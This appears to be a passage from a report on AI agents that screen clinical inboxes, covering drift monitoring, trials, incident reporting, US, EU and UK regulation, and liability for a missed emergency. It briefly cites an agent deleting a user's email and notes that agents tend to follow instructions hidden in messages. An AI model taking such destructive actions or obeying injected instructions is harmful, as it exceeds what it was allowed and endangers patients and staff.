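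The team proposes fixing the exact model version, scoring it every week on the same labelled notes, and having a person check 20 new notes a day. An alarm would sound if the F1 score fell by 5 percent or disagreement between the human and the model rose by 10 percentage points. When the vendor released a new version, the team would run all the labelled notes again and send 5 percent of live traffic to the new model, without using its answers. They would also reformat old notes to imitate new templates in the record software. The team had not yet evaluated these proposals when the paper appeared.

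For triage, the clinic should set the alarm to go off when sensitivity drops, since F1 can stay the same while the number of missed emergencies doubles. It should also read every emergency message that the old version caught and the new one misses. If the new version catches five more emergencies but misses five that the old one caught, its sensitivity doesn't change, but the five it misses may all be about strokes.

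Changes outside the agent are harder to notice. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* describes a hospital system where doctors' orders stopped filling in the drip rate on infusion pumps. Staff at first dismissed recent software upgrades as the cause. Usage data then showed more than 900 failures in two weeks, compared with 80 to 90 in the previous two months, and the upgrades turned out to be responsible. An inbox agent depends on the record software in the same way, so the clinic should send seeded messages through every folder on the day of an upgrade.

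### Where the effort went

Gallifant and colleagues estimate that prompts and model development took less than 20 percent of their effort in putting an agent into a hospital. The rest went into connecting data, validating the agent, showing that it was worth its cost, watching for changes in its behaviour, and deciding who was responsible for what. In Walsh's *5 ‘heavy lifts’ of deploying AI agents*, Gallifant calls the data connections probably the most underappreciated part.

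The estimate comes from one project and interviews with 21 people involved in it, so the split could be quite different at another hospital. But it fits the failures that clinics have had, such as the unknown queue in Spokane, where a better language model would not have helped.

Cost may be the biggest obstacle for small clinics. Gallifant and colleagues estimate that even a basic setup costs roughly $600,000 to $1 million a year, mostly for staff, and they consider message triage possible at that level only with compromises. A small clinic will probably have to buy an agent and rely partly on the vendor's tests. It can still afford seeded messages and a modest audit, which it needs because an agent that works in one hospital may fail in another.

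Their advice to start with daily batches of data, which are cheaper than a live feed, works for tests on past messages but not for live triage. The database their agent read was updated only about every 24 to 36 hours, so a triage agent that relied on it could see a message about chest pain a day late.

### Trials and incident reports

There is still little research on language models in live clinical use. *Large language models in real-world clinical workflows*, a systematic review from September 2025, covered only four deployed systems, including a therapy aid and a tool for drafting replies. The Kenyan trial is newer and much larger, but it tested advice to clinicians during visits rather than screening of messages or schedules.

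The study by Anderson and colleagues tested something closer to inbox screening. As Xi explains, the researchers trained software on 40,000 labelled messages and used it to route messages at four outpatient sites. They compared the routed messages with unrouted ones from the same sites and the same two weeks, which is a good way to rule out seasonal changes or differences between clinics. However, the software was not an agent, since it only sorted messages into five categories, and the main results were about speed.

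A trial to settle whether an agent is safe would have to count missed emergencies with and without it. The trial would need about 200 urgent messages in each group to detect a fall in the share missed from 20 to 10 percent. If 1 percent of messages are urgent, independent clinicians would have to read about 40,000 messages to find those 400, which would take more than 1,300 hours at two minutes each. Several hospitals could share the work, and its cost would be modest compared with what a large health system spends on such software.

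Incident reports are cheaper and can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. A study of delays at the veterans' hospitals found the missing notifications and lost letters by pooling the hospitals' own investigations. The AI Incident Database, which recorded the deletion of Summer Yue's email, covers AI of all kinds. A useful report about a clinical agent would include the model version, the prompt, the records the agent opened, the rating it gave and the name of the person it alerted. Other hospitals need most of these details to check for the same fault.

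A low number of error reports is weak evidence of safety, since somebody has to notice an error before they can report it. A clinic that starts auditing its unflagged messages should expect the number of reports to rise, even if the agent hasn't changed.

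## Legal duties and who answers for a mistake

Even a well-tested agent will miss some emergencies, and an injured patient may then sue. Regulators decide how much a supplier must prove before it can sell the agent, and in both America and Europe they look mainly at the purpose the supplier sells it for. This works well for a scanner but poorly for an agent that screens an inbox, because patients can mention a symptom in any message.

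### When sorting software is a medical device in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress exempted several kinds of software. One exemption, included in the slides for FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), is for administrative support of a health care facility. Another is for clinical decision support, which helps clinicians decide on a patient's care. To qualify, this software must meet four criteria:

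1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory devices, or patterns such as continuous glucose readings.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It offers recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

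FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated January 29, sets out the agency's current interpretation. FDA says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. It adds that automation bias gets worse when people have to act urgently. In FDA's examples, software that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke may fall outside device rules, but the same software is a device if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

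At a briefing in March, FDA staff explained that urgency used to count under both the third and fourth criteria and now counts only under the fourth. The agency has relaxed enforcement of the third. It does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. An agent that looks for emergencies fails the fourth criterion, so the relaxed enforcement does not apply to it.

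The FDA also considers how much the software does by itself. Its definition of automation bias includes failing to act because no prompt came, as happens when an agent leaves an urgent message unflagged. The nurse then has no recommendation whose basis she can review.

The table applies the guidance to an inbox agent. These are inferences, not FDA rulings.

| What the agent does | Likely status | Reason |
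|---|---|---|
| Sends a question about parking to the front desk | Not a device | Administrative support |
| Reminds a doctor that a diabetic patient's blood test is due | Not a device, if the doctor can see why | Reminder based on a guideline |
| Flags messages that need an answer within hours | Device | Time-critical decision |
| Judges a photo of a swollen calf | Device | Analysis of a medical image |
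| Compares a patient's daily weights to detect fluid | Possibly a device | Repeated measurements can form a pattern |
| Tells a patient what to do about a fever | Device, though FDA may not enforce the rules | Advice to a patient, not a professional |

One agent could do all six tasks in a morning. The FDA can assess a product's device functions even if its other functions are exempt, so a supplier can't avoid regulation of a triage function by adding it to scheduling software. An agent sold only for scheduling is a harder case. If it doesn't look for symptoms at all, it may fall outside the device rules while being more dangerous than one that does.

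FDA's commissioner presented the January revision of its guidance as a cut in unnecessary regulation. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington found no fundamental shift toward deregulation. Covington's reading seems right, at least for urgent triage.

### What HIPAA requires

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs how American hospitals, clinics and insurers handle patients' data. Its Privacy Rule generally requires them to use and disclose only the minimum necessary for the purpose. The rule exempts disclosures from one provider to another for treatment. A hospital's internal use is not exempt, so the hospital has to decide which parts of the chart an agent needs. For example, it could justify letting the agent open a medication list to assess a sore throat, but it could hardly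 justify letting it see an insurance number.

HIPAA also requires a hospital to sign a business associate agreement with any outside company that creates, receives, stores or transmits patient data on the hospital's behalf. In this contract, the company agrees to limits on how it uses the data and promises to protect it and report breaches.

A hospital that downloads OpenClaw and runs it on its own computers doesn't need a business associate agreement with the project, because someone who only supplies software and never has access to patient data is not a business associate. The same applies to the volunteers who maintain other free software on the hospital's servers. Lee and colleagues are right that OpenClaw, an open-source project with no company behind it, can't sign such an agreement, but this matters less than they suggest.

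A hospital that runs the agent locally may still need agreements with other companies. If the agent sends messages to a commercial language model, the hospital needs an agreement with the company that runs the model. If it rents the server, it needs another with the cloud company, even if the data are encrypted and the cloud company has no key. Staff who reach the agent through an outside messaging app would also send patient data through the company that runs the app. A hospital could avoid all of these agreements only by keeping the model, the storage and the messages on its own equipment.

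Lee and colleagues' argument is stronger if it is about responsibility. A hospital that runs free software has no supplier with a contractual duty to fix flaws or report breaches, and it must do its own security assessment. But another company could host OpenClaw for hospitals and sign the agreement. Hospitals could therefore pay to get a signed agreement, but money can't remove the agent's tendency to follow instructions hidden in a message.

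### The European Union's postponed rules

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. An agent that only books rooms in a hospital would normally fall outside this category, so Lee and colleagues overgeneralize when they write that the Act classifies medical AI as high-risk.

Medical AI usually counts as high-risk under the Act because it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device rules require an outside body to assess it. Those rules generally require this assessment for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Annex III of the Act separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients. This clearly covers triage software in an emergency department, but whether it covers software that screens a family doctor's inbox is debatable, since most messages there are not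 emergencies.

The date when the high-risk duties begin to apply depends on how a system comes to be classed as high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Why the system is high-risk | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed use, such as emergency triage (Annex III) | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
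| Medical device or its safety component (Annex I) | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

An agent product already on the market before the new duties apply can stay on sale without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. This could encourage suppliers to launch early and discourage them from improving an agent. It isn't obvious whether replacing the underlying language model would count as a significant change.

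The same regulation narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Its preamble excludes AI intended only for purposes such as automation, convenience or service efficiency, and a supplier could easily describe a sorting agent that way. However, the definition still covers a component whose failure endangers people's health, which surely includes a triage function that marks a message about blood clot symptoms as routine.

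The medical device rules already apply, so patients still have some protection during the delay. But those rules may change too. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI. A supplier planning for 2028 can't yet know which set of rules will matter more.

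### The United Kingdom's position

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, including software. In September 2025 it set up an independent commission on AI in healthcare. Of the 761 responses to the commission's call for evidence, 73 percent disagreed that the current framework was sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026).

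The commission reported on September 10, 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) explains that the commission recommended staged authorisation, similar to L-plates for learner drivers in Britain. A new model would start work under close supervision and get fuller authorisation once it had performed safely in practice. The commission also wants continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. Patient Safety Learning's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review* reports a proposal for agents to demonstrate their ability over time before taking on more complex work, much as health professionals do.

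This would suit triage agents, because one approval before sale can't show how an agent will handle a particular clinic's messages. But MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) presents these ideas as recommendations, and the government has not yet responded. Until the law changes, suppliers and hospitals have to follow the existing device rules and clinical safety standards.

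In its advice on Copilot agents, NHS England is cautious about triage. But NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, lists triage among "administrative and operational tools", beside note taking and chatbots, in its *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues*. The list is only illustrative and doesn't affect whether a tool counts as a medical device, but a hospital manager who read it could easily conclude that sorting messages carries little clinical risk.

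### An urgent message read three days later

Suppose the man with the new knee writes to his surgeon at an English NHS hospital on Friday evening, and this time he describes his swollen calf in words. The agent rates the message as routine. On Sunday, part of a clot reaches his lungs and leaves him with lasting damage. A nurse opens the message on Monday evening and phones him at once.

England is a useful example because lawyers there have recently set out how existing law would apply. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The statement does not bind courts, and NHS Resolution notes that no case has yet clarified the standard of care for clinicians who use AI.

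#### The hospital

A patient harmed by an agent's mistake would most probably sue the hospital. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that an NHS trust has a non-delegable duty of care, which means it remains responsible for a patient's care even if it gives part of the work to someone else. The trust is therefore unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the agent was defective. It is also liable for its employees' negligence.

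The patient still has to prove that somebody fell below a reasonable standard. Perhaps the hospital never audited the unflagged messages, or knew that the agent missed complications after surgery and left it running. If the hospital had tested the agent carefully and relied on it reasonably, its lawyers would argue that nobody was negligent. Clyde & Co expect this defence when a clinician reasonably relies on a wrong output. The most important open question in the case is probably how far the hospital's non-delegable duty would help the patient then.

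The claim could also fail on causation. The patient must show that proper care would probably have prevented the injury. If prompt treatment would have prevented it in only 40 of 100 such patients, he would ordinarily fail to prove this, even if the hospital had been careless. The hospital could also argue that without the agent, the message would have waited until Monday because nobody read the inbox at weekends. That would weaken a claim about the agent, but the patient could then bring one about the weekend cover, especially if the portal had no warning that messages weren't read at weekends.

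#### The nurse

English courts usually apply the Bolam test to a clinician's conduct. A clinician is not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion would support what they did, provided that opinion stands up to logical analysis.

There is a serious argument for holding the reviewing clinician responsible. An agent has no legal personality, so the patient can't sue it, and if clinicians could blame the software for every mistake, they would have less reason to check its work. Their training and knowledge of the patient also allow them to catch errors that the agent can't. Clyde & Co conclude that clinicians remain responsible for applying professional judgement, and NHS Resolution expects them to check an AI result before using it to make a clinical decision.

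The objection to blaming the nurse is that she made no decision about this message, because the agent didn't show it to her. She couldn't follow advice to check the agent's output when she had no output to check. Clyde & Co also recommend that clinicians record why they agreed with an AI tool, but she couldn't record a reason for agreeing with a rating she hadn't seen. Blaming her would also do little to prevent the next injury, since she didn't choose the agent, its threshold or the weekend rota.

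In New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*, the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, warns that clinicians risk having to bear all the legal responsibility for a defective AI system. The society has a financial interest in limiting its members' liability, but its objection is fair because clinicians may have neither built nor bought the software.

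The objection is convincing if the hospital told the nurse to leave routine messages until Monday. It is much weaker if her job was to read every message the same day and she skipped this one because the agent had marked it as routine. The Bolam test allows for that difference because the standard is what a responsible nurse would have done in her position. She would also be unlikely to pay compensation herself, because NHS Resolution's schemes cover negligence by NHS staff who use AI in their work, even in ways the hospital hasn't approved. She might still face a disciplinary inquiry or an investigation by her professional regulator.

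#### The supplier

The hospital could try to recover some of the compensation from the company that sold the agent, either under their contract or under a 1978 law on sharing liability. A contract that promises only a "workflow tool" and excludes clinical use would make this harder. NHS Resolution advises hospitals to require suppliers to carry enough insurance and to agree on a clear way of recovering money after a claim. A hospital should settle these terms before it buys the agent, while it still has some bargaining power.

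The patient could also sue the supplier directly for negligence, but he would have to show that it owed him a duty of care and breached it. A product liability claim would be easier in one respect, because he would need to prove a defect but not carelessness. However, it is doubtful that software counts as a "product" under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 unless it comes inside a physical one. The Law Commission plans to review this definition.

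EU law is about to diverge from the British approach. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) compares that approach with the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which expressly treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A patient in Germany could therefore have a claim against the supplier that a patient in England might not have.

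The company that made the underlying language model is less likely to face a claim. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* summarises the taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. But a supplier that sells an agent for sorting patients' messages would struggle to argue that a missed emergency was unforeseeable.

In the United States, state law governs most malpractice claims, so the outcome of a claim could vary by state. Many American doctors are not employees of the hospitals where they work, which can make it harder to hold a hospital responsible for a doctor's mistake. Patients can't sue under HIPAA itself for a breach of that law.

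#### Proving what happened

Each of these claims depends on records. To decide whether the agent was at fault, the court would need to know which version was running on Friday, what part of the chart it opened, how it rated the message, and who could see that rating. NHS Resolution advises hospitals to record which tools and versions are in use and how staff considered the output. If a hospital protects privacy by deleting everything the agent read, it may be unable to defend itself or show that the supplier was at fault.

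The hospital should also record its own decisions, such as why it chose a particular threshold and when staff had to read the unflagged messages. These records could count against the hospital if they show that it knowingly left urgent messages unread over a weekend. They could also protect the nurse by showing that she followed the hospital's instructions.

Avoiding agents altogether may not always be legally safe. The taskforce's statement raises the possibility that a professional could be negligent for failing to use AI, such as a radiologist who ignores a system that is effective at finding tumours. A hospital that still reads messages in order of arrival could one day face a similar argument. For now it would have a good defence, because no trial has shown that an inbox agent misses fewer emergencies than the hospital's staff.
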